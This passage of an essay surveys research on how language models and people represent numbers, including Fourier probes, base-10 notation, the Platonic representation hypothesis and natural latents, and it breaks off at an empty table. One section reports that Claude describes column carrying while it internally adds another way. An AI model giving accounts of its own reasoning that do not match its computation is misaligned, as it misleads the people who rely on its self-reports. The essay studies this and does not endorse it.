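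The addition relies on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of layer 18. They fall into groups whose responses repeat each time the sum rises by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that part of the layer instead, accuracy fell only to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gave more probability to the months on either side of the correct month.

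A person who thinks of August as the eighth month might do the same calculation, adding 6 to get 14 and then subtracting 12. But the model's code for 14 is strange, because it consists of several remainders, each represented by its own group of neurons.

The study also shows that a clear geometric pattern may have little to do with the calculation. At the point in the prompt where the model adds, the circle of months doesn't reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the sum. But Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and only questions that count forwards. To make the model give a different month, they had to use Fourier features at ten times their normal strength, so the model may also use other information.

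### How closely models agree

Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three models they studied. If the helix is a common solution, the number vectors of different models should be similar even in the details of their geometry. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, began by asking how precise the vectors are. They used embeddings from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, whose vocabularies have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. Each number has only one embedding, so they trained probes on some numbers and tested them on others.

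A probe that assumed the embeddings were made of waves recovered the exact number almost every time in nearly all of the models. Probes that assumed an evenly spaced or logarithmic line did worse. The wave-based probe scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, so its accuracy depended on information in the original embeddings. The rough readings that Zhu and colleagues got with a logarithmic probe may therefore reflect the probe more than the models, although some of their numbers were harder to read because they had ten digits.

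In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those numbers to fit the pattern of the others, the model's error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is weak evidence that the pattern matters for addition, because it comes from four tokens in one model.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, then compared models from these families directly. They measured the similarity of every pair of number embeddings in each model, and checked whether pairs that were similar in one model were also similar in another. The match was consistently closer for numbers than for 1,000 other word pieces that all the models share, though the Phi models matched the rest less well.

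They also ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength, and all the models had the same top 63. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose 63 as the largest cutoff at which every model agreed. Still, the embeddings of tokens other than numbers didn't show the same agreement.

The periodic pattern persists in the layers after the embeddings. Probes trained on one middle layer of a small Llama model could read numbers from most of its other layers. Pushing models' activations towards the pattern for the right answer corrected up to 30% of their wrong multiplications and 42% of their wrong divisions. Because the push supplies the right answer, this shows that later layers can use the pattern, but not that an unclear pattern caused the mistakes.

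The code is not quite universal. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B show little of the wave pattern, and the wave-based probe decodes them poorly. Yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that this model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. The model may build circles in later layers or add in some other way. Štefánik and colleagues say they excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, which would leave this one out. They also note that their models learned mainly from English, whereas Chinese and Japanese group large numbers by ten thousands.

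### Periodic spikes that nothing can read

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that spikes in a Fourier transform are not a reliable sign that a model has learned about remainders, although several researchers have treated them as one. They found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large language models of several designs, as well as GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a vector without a language model.

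Spikes at the same periods appear even without a model, if you count how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a collection of text and apply a Fourier transform to the counts. This is presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours. But knowing how often a number occurs, say 4,000 times, doesn't help you decide whether it ends in 3 or 7.

Fu and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which a linear probe tries to read a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

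κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the divisor, and 1/T is the accuracy of random guessing. For last digits, T is 10, so a κ of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of them right.

They trained several networks of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. One was a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Two others were a Gated DeltaNet, which is a recent design, and an LSTM, which is an older one. Both read text in order and keep a running summary. All three networks had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. But the probes for last digits scored 85 on the transformer, 78 on the Gated DeltaNet and about 0 on the LSTM, even though the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

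### Why a spike isn't enough

A theorem by Fu and colleagues explains how this can happen. Let Φ_T be the total strength of the variation in the embeddings at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on). The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can read remainders after division by T better than chance.
- For any T of at least 2, any strength C and any small margin ε, there are embeddings for which Φ_T is greater than C but no linear probe has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

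The first part holds because Φ_T measures how far apart the average embeddings for the different remainders are, so the averages coincide when it is zero. Only probes that depend on differences between averages must then fail. A linear probe can sometimes beat chance when two groups have the same average but one is more spread out. The second part holds because the averages can be far apart while the individual numbers are thoroughly mixed together.

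Fu and colleagues prove the second part with an embedding that has only one entry. Any number n can be written as n = mT + r, where r is its remainder and m is the number of complete Ts it contains. With T = 10, 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. The embedding is:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

A controls how far apart different remainders are, and B controls how far apart numbers with the same remainder are. Φ_T depends on A but not on B.

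If A is 5 and B is 0.03, then 7 is at 35, 17 is at 35.03 and 997 is at 37.97, while the numbers ending in 8 start at 40. The last digits form ten separate clusters, which a linear probe can read easily. If B is 31 instead, 7, 17 and 27 move to 35, 66 and 97. The number 11 is at 36, between 7 and 8, and numbers with different endings are mixed together along the line. The spike at period 10 is still there, but a linear probe can hardly do better than chance.

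When A is 1 and B is 10, e(n) equals n, which gives an ordinary number line. A number's position on this line determines all its digits, but no linear probe could get the last digit right for more than 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999. A vector can therefore contain information that a simple probe cannot read.

The same thing seems to have happened in the LSTM. Its embeddings differ by last digit, but they also vary a great deal among numbers with the same last digit, in ways that obscure the difference. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, the probe's score rose from chance to 85 for odd and even and to 39 for last digits. The text was the same, so the failure came from the details of the network's design.

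This weakens some of the evidence that models agree with one another. If word counts alone can produce spikes at 2, 5 and 10, the shared frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found could partly reflect how often people write certain numbers. The probes of Kadlčík and colleagues are better evidence because they read exact values. The experiments on Llama and GPT-J are better still because they changed the models' answers.

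### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer many times on altered versions of its data to find out which features of text make remainders readable. Some versions limited which tokens the model could see together, and others replaced the numbers. The table gives the probe's score for last digits.

| Change to the training data | Score (κ, %) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
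| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

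The spikes survived all of these changes, but readable remainders depended on several kinds of information, none of which accounts for the full score alone. The model learned something about last digits from the words around a number, since it scored 45 even when no two numbers appeared together. It also learned from other numbers nearby, the only source left when the researchers swapped in numbers from elsewhere.

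The training algorithm also mattered. Replacing one common method of adjusting the parameters with another lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72. Even so, the large published models that Fu and colleagues tested, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, all scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

You can tell from a number's last digit whether it is even or divisible by 5, but finding its remainder after division by 7 takes arithmetic. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 were at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where they scored 84. Probes for division by 9 scored 92 in DeepSeek-V3, and probes for division by 3 did well in several smaller models. So the most capable model in the group had learned remainders that can't be read directly from a number's decimal form.

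### Changing the base

People have counted in many bases, but the text that models learn from mostly uses base 10. To test whether the periods of 2, 5 and 10 come from this convention, Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on addition problems with numbers of up to six digits, written in base 10, 15 or 16.

With base 10, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 perfectly. With base 15, they could read remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

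Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If two divisors have no common factor, a number's remainders after division by each determine its remainder after division by their product. For example, if a number is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 7. A model can therefore find the last digit in base 10 by solving two easier problems, finding the remainders for 2 and 5. In base 15 it can use 3 and 5. Base 16 can't be split this way because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

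This explains why base 10 and base 15 differ, but it doesn't fully explain the failure in base 16. A number's last digit in base 16 still shows whether it is odd or even, and the sum of two last digits wraps around after 15. The model could have learned a circle with a period of 16 or 2, and it isn't obvious why it learned neither.

How a tokenizer splits numbers also matters. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so to add 700 and 600 at the end of a longer number, the model must write 300 and carry 1 to the next group. In effect, it must find the remainder after division by 1,000. Transformers that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits this way all developed the same spikes and near-perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer was a single token, the model didn't need to find that remainder. The spikes then varied with the training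 algorithm and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance.

The periods therefore come from human notation and how engineers split it into tokens, not from quantity itself. Nothing about seven objects makes their remainder after division by 5 more natural than their remainder after division by 3. A model that learned arithmetic from a society that counted in fifteens would probably represent the same numbers on circles with different periods.

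### A schoolbook explanation for another method

When a pupil adds 36 and 59 in columns, writing the 5 of 15 and carrying the 1 amounts to finding a remainder after division by 10, which resembles what the models do. Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and describe decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. But the pupil works one column at a time and links the columns by carrying, whereas GPT-J seems to work with the whole number at several periods at once.

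Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimates a rough total and finds the last digit separately, also doesn't appear to carry digits. It can combine a rough total near 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95. Like people, it uses a memorised table of one-digit sums to find the last digit. It isn't clear whether Claude's method is a version of the Clock algorithm, because a table could give the same result without adding angles.

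When asked how it adds, Claude nevertheless describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but no text showed it how to add within a single pass through its network, so it developed its own method during training. On this view, Claude is describing how people add rather than hiding its own method, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its computation.

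This limits what we can learn by asking a model about its concepts. Claude's explanation is good evidence that it knows the column method, and it could probably follow that method if it wrote out the steps. But Claude would have been just as likely to give the same explanation if its network added by carrying, by rotating helices or by looking up every answer in a table.

Models from different developers thus use closely similar codes for numbers, representing 37, for example, as a set of angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. People can tell odd numbers from even ones and read off a last digit, but psychologists have no evidence that anyone represents numbers this way. Perhaps nobody has looked closely enough. Even so, the fact that several models share a concept is not, by itself, a reason to think that people share it too.

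## Why models' number concepts resemble ours

People and language models both arrange numbers in order of size and space the small ones further apart. They do so even though people learn about quantity by looking at things, handling them and counting them, while language models have only text. The four main explanations for this resemblance make different predictions about a model that learns without any human text, for example from images.

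One explanation is that our number concepts reflect the structure of the world. Seven stones are more than six and fewer than eight, so any system that models the world well will represent them that way. If so, a capable model trained without text should develop number concepts like ours, perhaps including exact ones. A more modest explanation is that small quantities are more common than large ones, and any learner with limited precision does best to devote most of it to the quantities it encounters most often. In that case, a model trained without text should develop a compressed scale if its data has the same imbalance, and a different scale if it doesn't.

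It is also possible that models inherit their number line from human writing, as they inherit English spelling. A model trained without human text would then have no particular reason to represent numbers as we do. Or the resemblance might come from the measurements, if researchers' methods find similar patterns in almost any two systems. In that case, a model trained without text should appear as humanlike as any other, and so should an untrained network.

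More than one explanation could be right. For instance, the compressed scale might come from the statistics of quantity, and the circles with a period of ten might come from how people write numbers.

### Why a compressed scale carries more information

Efficient coding is the theory that brains use their limited capacity to carry as much information as possible about what they usually encounter. Suppose a learner has only 30 internal states for the numbers from 1 to 1,000. A state it rarely uses is mostly wasted, so the states carry the most information if the learner uses all 30 equally often.

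The best way to divide the states among numbers depends on how common each number is. Suppose the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, so that 10 turns up a tenth as often as 1. There are about ten times as many numbers between 10 and 100 as between 1 and 10, but each is about a tenth as common, so the two ranges come up roughly equally often, as does the range from 100 to 1,000. Each range should therefore get about ten states. In the lowest range, that allows one state per number, but in the highest, each state has to cover about 90 numbers.

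Every tenfold step then takes up the same share of the code, as it does on a logarithmic line. A number's position in the code is the share of all occurrences that belong to numbers no larger than it. The area under the curve 1/x between 1 and n is the natural logarithm of n, so a number's position grows with its logarithm.

To see whether text meets this condition, Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, a little more slowly than 1/n. Applied strictly, the equal-use rule then predicts that each tenfold step will be about 1.7 times as long as the one before. That ratio would be 1 on a logarithmic line and 10 on an evenly spaced one. AlQuabeh and colleagues measured lower ratios in all six models they tested, between 0.54 and 1.33. So the rule gets the shape roughly right, though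 models seem to compress numbers slightly more than it predicts.

As Cacioli acknowledges, this evidence is only a correlation. A better test would change how often each number appears in the training text and check whether the spacing changes too. It also isn't obvious why a network would need to limit its precision. A brain needs more energy and neurons to be more precise, but a language model has no metabolism. Cacioli suggests that numbers have to share a limited set of dimensions with everything else the model represents.

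Frequency alone can't explain the number line. Cacioli also examined 26 nouns that were about as common as the 26 numbers in the study. The nouns didn't form a similar line, and the distances between them depended on their meanings and hardly at all on their frequencies. Efficient coding explains how far apart a learner should place the numbers once they are in order, but not how the learner discovers the order.

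### Who decides how often numbers occur

Small numbers are common in text partly because small groups are common in the world. *Testing the Emergentist Theory of Number Perception Development* (Long and Odic, 2025) reports that natural scenes contain fewer than ten objects far more often than they contain more than ten. But writers also choose which quantities to mention and how precisely to state them.

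Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured how often the number words from 1 to 99 appear in books in six languages. The frequencies fell roughly as 1/n², much more steeply than on web pages. Numbers written as digits in books had a very similar profile, so counting words instead of digits doesn't fully explain the difference. It may come from the kinds of text or the ranges of numbers in the two studies. If frequencies fall as 1/n², the equal-use rule predicts that the interval between 1 and 2 takes up about half of the number line, which is more compression than any model shows.

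Besides round numbers, writers in all six languages also favour numbers with small factors. They use 24 more than 26, and 36 more than 34, even though 36 is larger. The preference for multiples of 2 and 3 remained when Pajot and colleagues left out multiples of 5 and 12, so round numbers and dozens don't fully explain it. This pattern looks human, since groups of 24 presumably aren't much more common in nature than groups of 26.

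Pajot and colleagues regard the frequencies as a cultural fact, which they try to explain by proposing that people build number concepts by adding and multiplying smaller ones, and use a number more often if it is easier to build. A model of this process with three adjustable values accounted for 83% of the variation in frequency, although it missed the peaks at multiples of ten. They also cite earlier work concluding that people's mental representation of number, including Weber's law, helps cause the overall decline in frequency.

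If that is right, the efficient-coding explanation is partly circular. People have trouble telling large numbers apart, so they mention them less often, and a model trained on their writing then compresses large numbers because they are rare. The model's compression would fit the statistics of its data, as efficient coding predicts, but it would also be inherited from human minds.

### Number in networks that see but don't read

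Vision networks can avoid this problem because they can learn from images without reading any text. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) showed sets of dots to a network that had learned only to classify objects in photographs. Some of its units each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and less strongly to numbers further from it. Neurons in monkeys' brains behave similarly. This looked like evidence that number emerges from seeing the world, without language or any training in counting.

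Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, then found such units in a network with random connections that had never seen a photograph. They concluded that the basic design of a visual system is enough to produce a rudimentary sense of number. But Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, had already argued that the original analysis used too few images for the number of units it searched, so some units would seem to prefer a number by chance, even in an untrained network. Kim and colleagues' finding could therefore be evidence either that a sense of number is innate or that the measurement is faulty.

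Long and Odic describe another network, built by Testolin and colleagues, that learned to reproduce pictures of objects after compressing them through a layer smaller than the picture. It developed number-specific units, and its number judgments became more precise with training, much as children's do with age. If children learn about number this way, they should judge it best in displays that resemble the scenes they learned from.

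To test this, Long and Odic showed 116 children, aged five to eight, displays of 7 to 32 white rectangles for half a second each and asked how many there were. Some displays kept the positions and sizes of objects in real photographs, and others were artificial. Half the children saw mostly small sets, as in natural scenes, and the other half saw all set sizes equally often. Neither difference affected the accuracy of the children's estimates. Children who saw mostly small sets gave less variable estimates, but this effect disappeared when the researchers included the children they had excluded for erratic answers.

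These results are weak evidence against a simple version of the theory. By the age of five, children have seen so many things that they may do equally well with any display, so the experiment would be more informative with babies. Vision networks are also influenced by people, who decide what to photograph. At best, these networks show that rough quantity, not exact number, can emerge without words.

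### How words that occur together form circles and lines

A model that learns from text could discover the order of the numbers from the company they keep. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how this happens for months, years and places. They began with simple word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant score is approximately:

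score(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would by chance. The method gives each word a vector so that two words with a high score have vectors pointing in similar directions.

Suppose the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January is as strongly associated with March as June is with August. Every month then has the same pattern of associations, shifted along the calendar. The vectors should reflect this, so moving every month forward by one place should leave all the distances between vectors unchanged. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle have this property.

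Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors in such a case consist of sine and cosine waves. If the score falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave, which completes one cycle per year, is the strongest, and faster waves add smaller ripples. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as the years of history, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can recover a year's position from this curve by combining the waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

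The circle of months doesn't depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur near one another, embeddings with 1,000 entries still put the months in a circle in the right order. The order came from the other words that months appear with. "Ski", for example, appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't help.

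*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof to many other kinds of symmetry. Whenever a set of words can be rearranged without changing the co-occurrence statistics, the possible rearrangements determine the kind of geometry the words' embeddings will have.

The experiments by Karkada and colleagues concern time and place, so applying the theory to numbers takes an extra step. Numbers would form a logarithmic line if their co-occurrence depended on their ratio, so that 10 was as strongly associated with 20 as 100 is with 200. A circle with a period of ten would require numbers with the same last digit to appear in similar contexts. Both patterns are plausible, but they would need to be measured.

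Both the world and human convention can shape a model's concepts through co-occurrence, so co-occurrence is compatible with the other explanations. The year is a real cycle, and words for weather follow it. Its division into twelve months is a convention, and models trained on the text of a society with thirteen months would represent them as a circle of thirteen points. Similarly, the order of the numbers is the same in any notation, but the periods of the circles on which models represent them depend on the notation, as Fu and colleagues showed with their base-15 models.

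### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest case that the world imposes the structure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to images and sentences. One proposed cause is that few representations are good for many tasks, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer options. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution.

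To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

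Agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on 1,024 captioned pictures, which means that about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues accept that different senses may limit convergence, since touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

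### What survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. Longer vectors increase chance resemblance, so wider models get higher scores. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck.

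Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and then finding the best match again. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can go by chance. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

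For example, a raw score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So more capable language models matched vision models more closely on which items are near each other, but there was little evidence that the overall geometry, or even the distances between neighbours, matched. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

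These studies compare pictures with captions, but the distinction matters for number too. The two nearest neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8 on both an evenly spaced line and a logarithmic one, and the same holds for nearly every other number. A test based on two neighbours would therefore find almost perfect agreement between the Mundurukú's compressed line and American adults' evenly spaced one. It could show that two systems put numbers in the same order, but not that they space them alike.

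Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the pool of captioned pictures to 15 million, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many options, the vision model can match a picture of a car to others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to others about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they are different. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

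*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Gröger and colleagues about what converges. It links all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then compares the trees across models. The trees became more alike as models improved, even after calibration, and the trend weakened only when the lengths of the links also had to match. The paper infers that models converge globally on which things are related, but not on the distances between them.

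Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the links the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the earlier evidence. The calibration may also overcorrect. The best real match can come from one pair of layers and the highest chance score from another, so calibration can lower a large model's score by more than chance raised it. In one family of models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of taking the best match, the trend remained positive. They regard global convergence as an open question.

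### Similarity without a shared subject

Untrained networks provide the most striking support for the measurement explanation. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A high score can therefore come from a shared design. But this is less of a problem for the research on number, because a flaw in a similarity score couldn't explain the results of that research's shuffled controls and causal interventions.

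Even if the similarity is real, that doesn't show where it came from. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models agree because they all learn which objects have which attributes, with errors that shrink as they see more examples. Consistent with this, the paper reports that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. If the same is true of numbers, models should agree more about 10 than about 977, but that difference would depend partly on how often people write each number.

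Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Two models could share both the state and the ambiguity. Landau and Keren think we have to look at how the rest of the system uses a state to find out what it represents. Their argument shows that similar geometry is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but it doesn't rule out that models converge on reality.

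Comparisons with brains show more directly whether models resemble people. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used language models to predict brain activity, and judged that they mostly support convergence. Larger models usually predicted brain activity better. But in one of the studies, by Lin and colleagues, this advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers allowed for larger models' longer vectors. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem with vector length in comparisons between models.

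### A model that never hears a number word

Suppose researchers recorded years of conversation in a community without exact number words, such as the Pirahã, and trained a language model only on the transcripts. To test the model without numerals, they could ask speakers to describe videos of three, seven or eight fish being shared out, give the model the descriptions, and check whether its activations track the number of fish.

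If the world imposes number concepts, the model should represent quantity and, given enough speech, distinguish seven from eight. The speech would have to reflect that difference, because no model can recover information its data lacks. It might do so indirectly, for instance if people mention that one fish is left over when two families share seven but not when they share eight. If the statistics of quantity shape number concepts instead, the model should develop a rough, compressed scale, provided people talk about small groups more than large ones.

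If models inherit their number concepts from the people whose text they learn from, a model should make the same distinctions as those people. A model trained on Pirahã speech would distinguish relative amounts such as "fewer" and "more", but would have no concept of "exactly seven" and no circles of period 2, 5 or 10. If the resemblance comes from the measurements instead, an untrained network described in the same way should seem just as human as the trained one.

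The results on months come closest to supporting the first prediction, because they show that a model can recover a structure from the traces it leaves in how other words are used. But the names of the months were still in the vocabulary, and only the links between them were missing. Networks that learn from images are closer to a model without number words, and there is evidence that they converge too. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence, limited by the models' design, among models that predict how a visual scene will change, but this doesn't show that they develop exact number.

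The Pirahã provide the most relevant evidence about "exactly seven". They see and handle the fish as well as talk about them, yet they lose track of exact quantities once a set is out of sight. A model trained only on their speech would have less evidence. It could still do better, because memory wouldn't be its difficulty, but capable learners can clearly experience the world without acquiring exact number.

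A more practical version of the experiment would be to delete every numeral and number word from ordinary English text before training. The result would be harder to interpret, because people who can count wrote the remaining text. Words such as "both", "twice", "pair" and "dozen" would have to go too, but the text would still often mention prices that had doubled, teams that were a player short and bills that didn't add up.

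## When concepts are guaranteed to translate between minds

Researchers have measured how closely the number concepts of particular models resemble people's, but the next model could be different. Ruling that out would require a proof that, under stated conditions, one mind's concepts always determine another's.

Quine gave the standard reason for doubting that such a proof exists. He argued that two theories can predict exactly the same observations and still have different inner structures. For example, mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 contains 0, 1 and 2. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number contains only the one before it, so 3 contains just 2. Although 1 is a member of 3 only in von Neumann's version, both versions give the same answer to every arithmetic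 problem, such as 12 for 7 + 5, so no calculation can show which is right.

Quine made a similar argument about language. As *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains it, two translation manuals can both fit everything speakers say and yet translate the same sentence into two sentences that aren't equivalent. Quine was arguing against what he called the myth of a museum, in which meanings are the exhibits, words are the labels, and switching languages only changes the labels.

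The two ways of building numbers from sets are less troubling than rival translations, because a simple rule converts each number in one version into its counterpart in the other, and every sum still comes out right. Someone sharing out marbles needs only a rule like that, even if the numbers differ in their inner structure. The useful question is when such a rule must exist.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

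One answer is that the world gives minds few good concepts to choose from. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed that most of our high-level concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. He divided the idea into three claims: for most physical systems, such a summary is much smaller than the system itself; people's everyday concepts are these summaries; and many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

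Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate this with Wentworth's example of a turning gear. You can estimate how fast the gear is turning from the atoms in any small patch of it, but you can learn almost nothing about a distant patch from the exact velocity of one atom. A mind with limited capacity therefore has good reason to track the rotation and ignore the individual atom. They also point out that people sometimes use the hypothesis's name without distinguishing the idea that different minds learn similar concepts from the idea that those concepts consist of information that many parts of a system share.

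Along with the measured convergence between networks, the ease with which people learn words is evidence for the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must rule out most of its possible meanings before they hear it. Number words are an awkward exception, because children learn their meanings slowly. By the same reasoning, "exactly seven" isn't among the meanings that children have ready.

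### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell set out to find when translation is certain to work. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations, but may explain the observations with different latents. A latent is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin.

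A latent Λ mediates between the observations if it explains all the dependence between them:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and then another thousand. The first batch helps you predict the second, because you can use it to estimate the bias. If you already know the bias, the first batch doesn't help at all, so the bias mediates between the batches.

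A latent Λ′ is redundant if you can work it out from either observation alone. In symbols, there are two functions for which

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since you can find it from any patch. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. It is redundant because any sizeable chunk of the gas has the same temperature. It mediates because, once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict those of a distant one.

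Their central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. Once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match, because both equal Λ′. If two coins always match, they can be independent only if each one always lands on the same side. Likewise, once Λ is fixed, Λ′ can have only one value, so Λ determines Λ′.

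If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it can always be computed from any latent of Bob's that mediates. If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation works in both directions.

Conversely, only a natural latent comes with this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. This counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from being told X₁ again. He could also use X₂. For her latent to translate in both cases, Alice must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy. Her other concepts may still translate into Bob's actual ones, but she can't be sure in advance.

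Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out how errors add up. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, someone who knows the mediator has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about the redundant variable. For the two batches of a thousand flips, they take the more common side in the first batch as the redundant variable. The same side is nearly always more common in the second batch, unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first. Doubling this shows that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

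### Counting a flock

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss counting, but their conditions are easy to apply to a flock of sheep that passes through a gate in the morning and again in the evening. Suppose no sheep joins or leaves during the day, and nobody knows the flock's size beforehand. Whether the exact count is a natural latent depends on what an observer at the gate can see.

| What each look reveals | Does the count explain all the dependence? | Does each look give the count? |
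|---|---|---|
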